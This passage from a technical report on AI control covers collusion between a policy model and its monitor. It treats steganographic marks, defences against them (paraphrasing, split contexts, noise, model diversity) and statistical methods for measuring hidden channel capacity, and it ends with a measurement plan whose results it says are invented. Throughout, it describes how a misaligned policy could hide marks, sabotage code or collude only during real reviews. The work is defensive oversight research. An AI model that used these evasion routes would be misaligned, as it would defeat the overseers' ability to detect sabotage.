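Withholding or distorting material also makes an honest monitor less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the loss by giving three judge models 1,100 claims with and without the source document. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, was between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it. Chance would give 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was no better at making up for the missing document.

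A monitor may need much less than the full document. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Trusted software could select passages for a monitor in the same way. However, the selection depends on the claims in the output, so a misaligned policy could influence which passages the monitor sees and perhaps keep it from seeing those that expose a fault.

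Kumar and colleagues found that a wrong source document caused more false alarms than a missing one. There were 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with a document from a different question, 12.4 with no document, and 7.5 with the right one. This favours splitting contexts over adding heavy noise, since a monitor given a distorted file may rely on it.

Feedback from a poorly informed monitor can also make the policy's work worse. In a test of instruction following, a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise instead raised the share to 87%. An overseer who limits what the monitor sees should be wary of sending the monitor's comments back to the policy.

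### Evidence from code review

The evidence on code is more mixed. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026), experienced engineers labeled 1,505 review comments by how much context a reviewer would need to make them. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments, while 518 needed the whole file and 233 needed other files or background on the change. A monitor that reads only the changed lines could therefore miss up to half of the useful comments.

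The measured loss was smaller. Given only the changed lines and the change's title and description, GPT-5.2 made 51% of the comments that needed no further context and 43% of those that supposedly needed the whole repository.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adding code found by keyword search cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 31%. This appears to be a labelling error, because their separate results for the three levels of context imply overall totals that match the keyword-search rows of other models. When the rows are reassigned, neither keyword search nor search by meaning changes any model's F1 score by as much as one percentage point. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) also found a smaller effect from context, with an improvement of 3.76 points in its best setting.

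*SWE-PRBench* (Deepak Kumar, 2026) found that more context made code reviews worse. Eight models reviewed 350 proposed changes, and all eight did best with the least context. Even then, they found only 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Kumar attributes the decline to the way attention spreads over long contexts. That explanation is doubtful, because the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is short for these models.

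These benchmarks probably understate how much splitting the context impairs a monitor's ability to catch sabotage. They count issues that reviewers noticed in ordinary work. A policy hiding a flaw has a reason to make it depend on a distant file, the kind a split is likely to withhold from the monitor.

### The cost of noise

Judges are also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on reworded and reformatted responses and found that none was reliable on every benchmark. Layout changes, such as extra spaces and blank lines, generally hurt reliability more than rewording did, so even noise that leaves every word unchanged can make a judge less reliable. The worst result for rewording was 40% accuracy, when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded student essays on a six-point scale. But most of the tests used only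 ten items, so that figure probably means about four essays graded correctly out of ten.

Noise is especially harmful in a judge's instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an equivalent rewording of the instructions reversed the judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls this dependence on wording the "prompt lottery". Removing context that seems irrelevant can also matter. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge's agreement with human graders fell from 94% to 90% without a transcript that its grading rules never mentioned, though this is a difference of about four of the 93 answers.

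Lower monitor accuracy also makes collusion harder to detect. In the earlier case, a colluding monitor mistakes one unmarked output in 100 for a marked one. If noise raises the honest miss rate from 5% to 10%, the overseer needs about 10,000 planted cases instead of about 4,700. So noise that forces the policy to use a longer mark may also weaken the overseer's best test for marks.

Before adding noise, an overseer can measure its effect on a trusted monitor with the design used in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). The paper removes 25% or 50% of the links from a record of which legal clauses are still in force, and compares the judge with a simple program that looks up the answer in the same damaged record. This separates errors caused by missing data from errors in the judge's reasoning.

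### The defences compared

One bound covers most of the defences. Let T′ be the text that reaches the monitor, and let Z be the overseer's view before the policy writes. The protection that shared randomness can give a mark against planted cases is at most I(T′;Y|Z), and

I(T′;Y|Z) ≤ min{I(X;Y|Z), H(T′|Z)}.

The first limit comes from the data processing inequality, since the policy's text can depend on the monitor's view only through X. The second is the entropy bound behind fixed sampling. This bound does not cover a fixed convention in the weights, and a change of model is the only defence in the table aimed directly at such a convention.

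| Defence | Term that it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | H(T′\|Z), to at most the entropy of the meaning | Choices of content, and any wording that the paraphraser keeps or adds |
| Fixed sampling with verification | H(T′\|Z), to almost zero if the log is complete | Rounding errors, and signals in the policy's normal behaviour that the overseer can't recognise |
| Input noise | I(X;Y), and also I(X;Y\|Z) where the log has gaps | Topic, difficulty, repeated details and enough correlation for a longer mark |
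| Split contexts | I(X;Y\|Z), to H(B\|Z) | Files that both must read, conventions in the weights and the output itself |
| Different models | No term in the bound, but usually the chance that both follow the same convention | Focal points from similar training data, and all the random bits in common inputs |

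## How can the residual capacity be measured?

The design of the system gives an upper bound on the residual capacity. If the software between the two models can pass on only 32 different texts, no policy can send more than 5 bits per output. Experiments give a lower bound, because a model that gets 3 bits across in a test shows that the channel can carry at least 3. For two language models, the bounds are often far apart.

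### Design limits and failed attempts

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) obtained both bounds for one channel. A small language model read synthetic incident reports and wrote messages telling a receiver which of 16 routes each report should take. Every report also contained a private bit that the receiver didn't need. Pandey and colleagues altered the sender so that its messages revealed this bit, and a fixed decoder recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds.

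An error rate slightly above zero could still give a perfect score over 8,192 rounds, but a rate above about 0.037% would do so less than 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the messages carried at least 1 − h(0.00037) = 0.995 bits about the private bit.

For the upper bound, trusted software parsed each message and forwarded only the route, in fixed wording, or a rejection. This allows 17 possible texts, which can carry at most 4.1 bits, and nearly all of that is the route itself. The private bit could affect the forwarded text only through misrouted reports. Because the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, the information about it, in bits, was at most twice the error rate. With 1.4% of reports misrouted, no decoder could get more than 0.028 bits on average, even if it shared a secret key with the sender.

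This limit is an average, so it would help less against collusion, where a policy could hide a few rare marks among its errors. A monitor that has to read a program also cannot work from 17 fixed texts.

The same experiment shows that a decoder's failure is weak evidence that nothing leaked. When the sender was honest, the decoder recovered the private bit 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Yet a calculation from the model's own probabilities showed that the tokens carried about 0.26 bits of information about the private bit. The model had also stated at least one private field outright in 18.8% of its messages, despite an instruction not to. The decoder failed because it looked at the wrong feature. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha point out in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* that an analysis that ignores some of what an attacker could observe gives only a lower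 bound on the leak.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) raises a similar objection to a test that Anthropic has used to look for hidden content in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic trains one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compares their performance. Equal performance may mean that the reasoning hid nothing, but it could also mean that the paraphrase preserved the code or that neither copy learned to use it.

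A policy and monitor may also fail to coordinate in a test because they lack the skill, because they recognised the test, or because the tester gave them no reason to try.

### Estimating mutual information from a table

The most direct experiment sends known symbols and records what arrives. Suppose a tester has one instance try to convey a random bit to another, many times over, and counts how often each combination of sent and received bit occurs. Dividing the counts by the number of trials N gives estimated probabilities p̂, and putting these into the definition of mutual information gives the plug-in estimate

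Î = Σ p̂(x,y) log₂ [ p̂(x,y) / (p̂(x) p̂(y)) ].

The plug-in estimate is too high on average, because random unevenness in the counts looks like dependence. Suppose the sender transmits 100 bits, half of them 1s, and the receiver gets 28 of the 50 zeros and 28 of the 50 ones right. The plug-in estimate is 0.010 bits, but random guessing would produce an accuracy at least as far from 50% as the observed 56% about 27% of the time.

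The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the approximate bias, which for a table with r rows and c columns is

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2).

Here the correction is 0.007 bits, which leaves an estimate of 0.003 bits. The bias grows quickly with the size of the table. With 32 possible symbols on each side, 10,000 trials of a channel that carries no information still give an estimate of about 0.07 bits. With 1,000 trials, there is less than one trial per cell on average, and the correction becomes unreliable. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recommend using many more samples than the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

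Chatzikokolakis and colleagues tested a real server that shuffles emails so that an observer can't match senders to recipients. They compared six possible orders of incoming messages with six possible orders of outgoing ones, and estimated a capacity of 0.023 bits. The proportions in their table fit a total of 1,000 runs. With that many runs, a server that leaked nothing would give an estimate of 0.018 bits on average, and by the usual chi-squared approximation the estimate would exceed 0.027 bits only 5% of the time. So 0.023 bits is not evidence of a leak, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warn against reading it as one.

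They estimated capacity, the highest mutual information over all the frequencies with which a sender might use its symbols. A tester normally sends every symbol equally often, but a colluding policy doesn't have to. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same table to find the worst-case frequencies. It starts with equal frequencies and repeatedly increases those of the symbols whose effects differ most from the average.

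Capacity is still an average, but an overseer worried about a single act of sabotage needs a measure under which even a tiny chance of total loss counts as a disaster. According to Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, sampling is a poor way to estimate any such measure.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

A common shortcut is to skip the table and report 1 − h(a) as the capacity, where a is the receiver's accuracy. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, explains that this fails when a defence has destroyed the channel. The decoder may then give the same answer every time, so the mutual information is exactly zero. But its accuracy on a finite random sample will rarely be exactly 50%, and any other accuracy makes 1 − h(a) positive, so the shortcut almost always reports some capacity for a closed channel. At 48% accuracy, for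 example, it gives 0.001 bits.

Metere's error is small because the test sends 0 and 1 equally often. The error can be very large when signals are rare. Suppose the policy marks one output in 1,000 and the monitor never detects the mark. A decoder that always outputs "unmarked" is right 99.9% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.99 bits even though the channel carries no information.

Metere instead uses the table with the Miller–Madow correction and replaces negative results with zero. A decoder that always gives the same answer then correctly scores exactly zero. But a decoder that guesses at random still gets a small positive score about a third of the time, so a corrected estimate also needs a significance test.

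A simple permutation test can measure the bias in a leakage estimate and give a p-value. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026), which measures leaks from a quantum computing protocol, shuffles the secret labels 200 times and recomputes the estimate after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any real dependence on the labels, so the average of the shuffled estimates shows the bias, and the number that equal or exceed the original estimate gives the p-value. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

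The paper also gives a lower bound that avoids the bias altogether. Let S be the secret and T the observation. For any model q that predicts S from T,

I(S;T) ≥ H(S) + average of log₂ q(S|T).

The tester fits q on one part of the data and computes the average on the rest. If S is a fair bit and q always assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer, the bound is 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits. A bad q lowers the bound, sometimes below zero, but on average the bound never exceeds the true value.

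*AgentTell* (2026), a study of whether web-browsing agents reveal private information through their choices, notes that a confidence interval containing zero does not show that a channel is absent. It also warns that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, gives an interval of zero width when every session has the same result. Forty trials without a leak would give an interval from 0 to 0, although a true leak rate of 7% would produce such a run about one time in 20.

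Running more trials narrows the interval, and so does computing part of the system exactly instead of sampling it. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) applies this second approach to programs. For a ten-by-ten table, sampling two columns and computing the rest exactly gave a narrower interval than sampling all ten. If the monitor's verdict is a single token, an overseer with the monitor's weights can do the same by reading the probability of "pass" directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

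### The limit on certifying large amounts

Some quantities are too large to establish by sampling. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that gives a valid lower bound with 99% confidence whatever the distribution of the data. From N samples, with N at least 50, such a method will with probability at least 96% report no more than

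2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A thousand samples can therefore certify about 27 bits at most, and a million about 47. Certifying 100 bits would take some 90 trillion.

The number of values a variable can take is estimated mainly from repeats among samples. If 1,000 samples all differ, the variable may have only 10 million equally likely values, since 1,000 draws would then have a 95% chance of containing no repeat, or it may have far more. Ten million equally likely values amount to about 23 bits, so a cautious estimate cannot be much higher.

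This doesn't affect tests for a coordinating signal of about 10 bits, but it means an overseer cannot tell by sampling pairs of contexts whether they share 300 random bits or 30. The overseer has to work that out from the files each instance reads. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. In their experiments this gave realistic estimates of large amounts of mutual information, but it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

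A tester can also avoid the limit by choosing the message, because its entropy is then known. If one instance tries to send a new random 128-bit message in each of 1,000 trials and the other recovers all of them, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 127 bits got through per message.

### What transcripts alone can identify

These estimates all require the tester to know what the sender was trying to convey. Pandey and colleagues ask how much an auditor who only reads messages, and doesn't know this, can find out. They generously assume that the auditor knows the exact probability of every message and how often each private state occurs, but not which state lay behind which message.

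The leakage can then be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on how closely the states and messages could be paired. For a fair private bit and two messages with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the maximum is 0.46 bits. The auditor can't narrow this range, because a sender that leaks nothing and a sender that leaks the maximum produce the same message frequencies. Knowing the correct route for every report doesn't help either. Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that route every report correctly and look identical to the auditor, but one reveals the private bit with certainty and the other reveals nothing about it.

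The auditor can tell these two senders apart if it has a trusted record of which state produced which message. An overseer with a complete log has part of such a record, since it can match every output to the prompt, files and random draws that produced it. But it usually lacks the most important fact, which is whether the work is bad. It learns this only for faults it planted itself or that somebody finds later. Even a full record is not enough if the policy and monitor share a secret key, because a signal encrypted with that key looks random to anyone without it.

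In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, general-purpose detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.50 at distinguishing the altered sender's messages from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance. A detector given information about how the sender had been altered scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. Against a second sender, whose message distribution was almost unchanged, the same detector scored only 0.54 on groups of 16, though the receiver still recovered the private bit in 97.7% of rounds.

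Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, states a ceiling for every test of this kind. Let D be the relative entropy, in nats, between honest and colluding transcripts, which measures how different their distributions are. A test that wrongly accuses a fraction α of honest transcripts can detect at most a fraction

α + √(D/2)

of colluding ones. If D is 0.005 and α is 1%, no test can catch more than 6%. Ghanem has yet to run the experiments that the paper proposes, but the ceiling is a mathematical result and does not depend on them.

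The ceiling rises as the collusion continues over more outputs. If the outputs are independent, their D values add, so for 100 outputs D is 0.5 and the ceiling is 51%. An auditor who examines many outputs may therefore catch a policy whose frequent signals slightly change its style, but not one whose signals leave the output distribution exactly the same.

Ghanem's ceiling applies to an auditor who only watches. An auditor who can also edit a message and rerun the receiver can use the receiver's reaction as further evidence.

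### What a message is worth to its receiver

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure hidden information by its usefulness. They give the same message to two models. One is the receiver, which may know a code. The other is a comparable trusted model that doesn't, which they call a sentinel and which serves here as an outsider. Both models do some task with a known right answer, with and without the message. The gain is the improvement in a model's best average score when it has the message, and the steganographic gap is

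gap = receiver's gain − outsider's gain.

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. It can be measured by the gap between how much the message improves the intended receiver's accuracy and how much it improves an outsider's. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. For example, if the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the outsider's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

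This measure needs no sample of innocent text for comparison. It also weights information by its importance, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, and useless bits produce none, however many there are. This makes it suitable for a monitor whose decision is a single bit.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models reading their own written reasoning, where the same model is both sender and receiver. In the simplest test, the outsider saw reasoning with a growing share of its words in cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no cipher to 1 with every word in cipher. With a smaller model as the outsider, the gap was negative when little of the text was in cipher, because the weaker model had more to gain from plain reasoning.

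In a second test, models were trained to use code words when keeping track of coin flips. One model used two code words and another used four.

| Receiver | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Any of the models | The same model | About 0 |

The outsider faced two unfamiliar words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps were very different. The number of code words is therefore a poor predictor of how much an outsider will understand.

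A third test is closer to the problem of copies. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training, but it was smaller when the outsider was an ordinary GPT-4.1 than when it was the more recent GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models of the same family may be able to partly decode each other's reasoning, or that GPT-5 may have been less likely to try. If the first explanation is right, an overseer who uses a copy of the monitor as the outsider could underestimate the gap.

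A steganographic gap of zero can mean that the text carries no signal, or that it carries one anyone can read. In another experiment, a model learned to write summaries of loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The trained and untrained models could both predict the loan decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A policy and monitor could still use a public signal like this, and the steganographic gap would not measure it.

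The result also depends on the task. One cipher scrambled words but left numbers alone. When the task was to solve a maths problem, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough to find the answer. The gap rose sharply on the same texts when the task was to find remarks about being tested. An overseer who picks the wrong task will therefore miss the gap. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a range of tasks based on specific threats, but no list can be complete.

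The definition uses each model's best possible score, which a tester can only approximate with prompts. Underestimating the outsider's score suggests a code where there is none, and a real code can be missed if the receiver's score is underestimated. A misaligned receiver might also answer badly on purpose to hide a code. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do well, since a receiver that got nothing from an ordinary message would look odd, and it can't imitate the outsider precisely without knowing which model the outsider is. It would be simpler for a colluding monitor to collude only during real reviews.

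### Comparing the monitor's reactions with an outsider's

Denamganaï uses partner–outsider positive listening (PoPLi) to measure, without a separate test, how the suspected partner responds in its ordinary job when a message's wording changes but its meaning stays the same. If the partner reacts more strongly than an outsider in the same position, the wording probably has a meaning for the partner that it doesn't have for others.

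The procedure works on logged runs.

1. Take the prompt that the partner actually received, and make a second version in which a paraphraser has reworded the suspect message.
2. Run a fresh instance of the partner's model several times on each version and record how often it chooses each action.
3. Compute the total variation distance between the two sets of frequencies, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions a.
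4. Do the same with an outsider, which is another instance of the model without the partner's private instructions, notes or memory.
5. Subtract the outsider's distance from the partner's, and average over many messages.

For a monitor that only passes or flags, the distance is the change in its pass rate. Suppose it passes the original text in nine runs out of ten and the reworded text in two, while the outsider passes the original in three and the reworded text in two. The distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so PoPLi is 0.6.

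Random variation alone produces some distance. For example, the share of heads in two sets of ten fair coin tosses differs by 0.18 on average. Denamganaï therefore runs each listener twice on the unchanged prompt and subtracts the distance expected from chance. Without this correction, a partner whose responses merely varied more than the outsider's would appear to be colluding.

The experiment used a simulated market with three buyers and three sellers over ten hours. In some markets, one seller used a feature of the wording in its messages to signal to a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. Denamganaï ran ten markets in each of five conditions and replayed 40 hours for every row of the table. The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets.

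| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a model that read all the sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
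| Code, with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. A reader given the messages did not separate them: it flagged nearly every market in which nobody colluded, and it flagged the fewest markets in the group with only the code. A reader that saw only the one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets.

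This was an easy case in several ways. The partner had explicit instructions to follow the code, the seller's messages came from a script, the paraphraser reliably destroyed the feature that carried the code, and neither party knew about the test. The replay results also depend on a fresh instance behaving like the original. The fresh instance's most frequent action matched the logged one in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

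PoPLi cannot detect a code carried by meaning. If both listeners respond only to a message's meaning, an ideal rewording changes neither listener's response, so the measure is zero even if the pair is colluding. A policy that signals through its choice of algorithm would therefore pass this test, and rewording its output as a defence would not remove the signal either.

PoPLi can also miss a convention because of the choice of outsider, and this matters more for copies. The outsider has the same weights as the partner, so it may follow any convention the weights contain. Both would then react to the rewording, and the difference between their reactions would shrink. Denamganaï proposes using a series of outsiders that each share different things with the partner. One would also get a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and another would be a different company's model. The convention is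 probably in the weights if PoPLi grows when the outsider has different weights, and in the pair's history if PoPLi disappears once the outsider knows that history.

The average can also hide a rare signal. If the policy marks one output in 1,000, a complete reversal of the monitor's verdict on the marked outputs adds only 0.001 to PoPLi. A sample of 40 outputs has only a 4% chance of including a marked one.

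### A measurement plan for one policy and monitor

Suppose the policy writes changes to a company's code, and the monitor, a copy of the same model, passes or flags each change. The overseer logs everything both instances read and can rerun either one. The plan below combines the methods above, and its results are invented.

The overseer first examines the design by listing the files that each instance reads, checking that the log contains every random detail they share, and counting the choices left in an output after rewording. Suppose the log has no gaps and about 12 bits of choice remain in the content of a typical change. The two instances then share no random bits that the overseer lacks, but a convention in their weights could still use those 12 bits.

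Trusted software then creates the test cases by inserting a known fault into 4,000 of the policy's real outputs, leaving the surrounding text unchanged. It also makes a second version of each output with the same fault but reworded comments, names and descriptions. The monitor reviews both versions in separate runs. Its pass rate on the reworded versions is the baseline.

A fresh copy of the monitor, without its notes or private files, and a different company's model each review the same 8,000 texts. The overseer also needs a positive control, because a negative result for the real monitor is uninformative if the comparison can't detect a known signal. For this control, the overseer instructs a test copy of the monitor to pass work with some harmless feature, adds that feature to a few hundred outputs, and checks that the comparison reveals it.

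The required precision determines the sample size. Each pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of outputs, and comparing the monitor with an outsider involves four rates. With rates between 5% and 8% and 4,000 outputs, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either side. With 1,000 outputs, the interval would extend 3 points either side. Outputs from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the overseer should resample whole projects when computing the final interval, as Denamganaï did with whole markets.

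| Reviewer | Passes faults in original wording | Passes faults in reworded version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| Fresh copy of the monitor | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5 |
| Different model | 6.2% | 5.9% | 0.3 |

The monitor's difference exceeds the fresh copy's by 0.5 points (interval −1.0 to 2.0), so there is no sign that the monitor's private notes matter. It exceeds the different model's by 2.7 points (interval 1.2 to 4.2), so something in the policy's wording makes its own model more lenient.

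The plug-in estimate of the mutual information between wording and verdict is tiny, at 0.003 bits per output, but two very different causes would give the same figure. The monitor could be slightly more lenient towards every output in a familiar style, or it could reliably pass a marked output about one time in 32 and treat the rest normally.

Repeated runs can separate marked outputs from faults that are hard to spot and from general leniency. The monitor passed 320 of the faults in their original wording, and the overseer reruns it ten times on both the original and reworded versions of each. A fault that is simply hard to spot will pass often in both versions, and general leniency will raise the pass rate a little across many outputs. A marked output will pass nearly every time in the original wording but seldom once reworded. If the overseer finds a group of such outputs, it should look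 for a common feature in one half and test it on the other, because a feature chosen and tested on the same data will look more predictive than it is.

To cover signals in the content, the overseer can have another model write its own solutions to the same tasks, then insert the same faults and compare the pass rates again. This test is weaker because a fault may be easier to see in one solution than in another.

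If the reruns find no output with a reliable reversal, the overseer can report that the monitor is about 3 points more lenient towards the policy's wording, probably because of a shared style. The overseer can also report with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 1,300 contains a wording mark that the monitor always acts on and the paraphraser removes. The report should name the tasks, the paraphraser and both outsiders, and should state that the wording test did not examine the remaining 12 bits of choice.

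That limit of one in 1,300 does not apply to a policy that marks only its own sabotage. In that case, the overseer has only the bad outputs that audits find later. If there are 30 of these and none shows a reversal, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad outputs that are marked is 9.5%.
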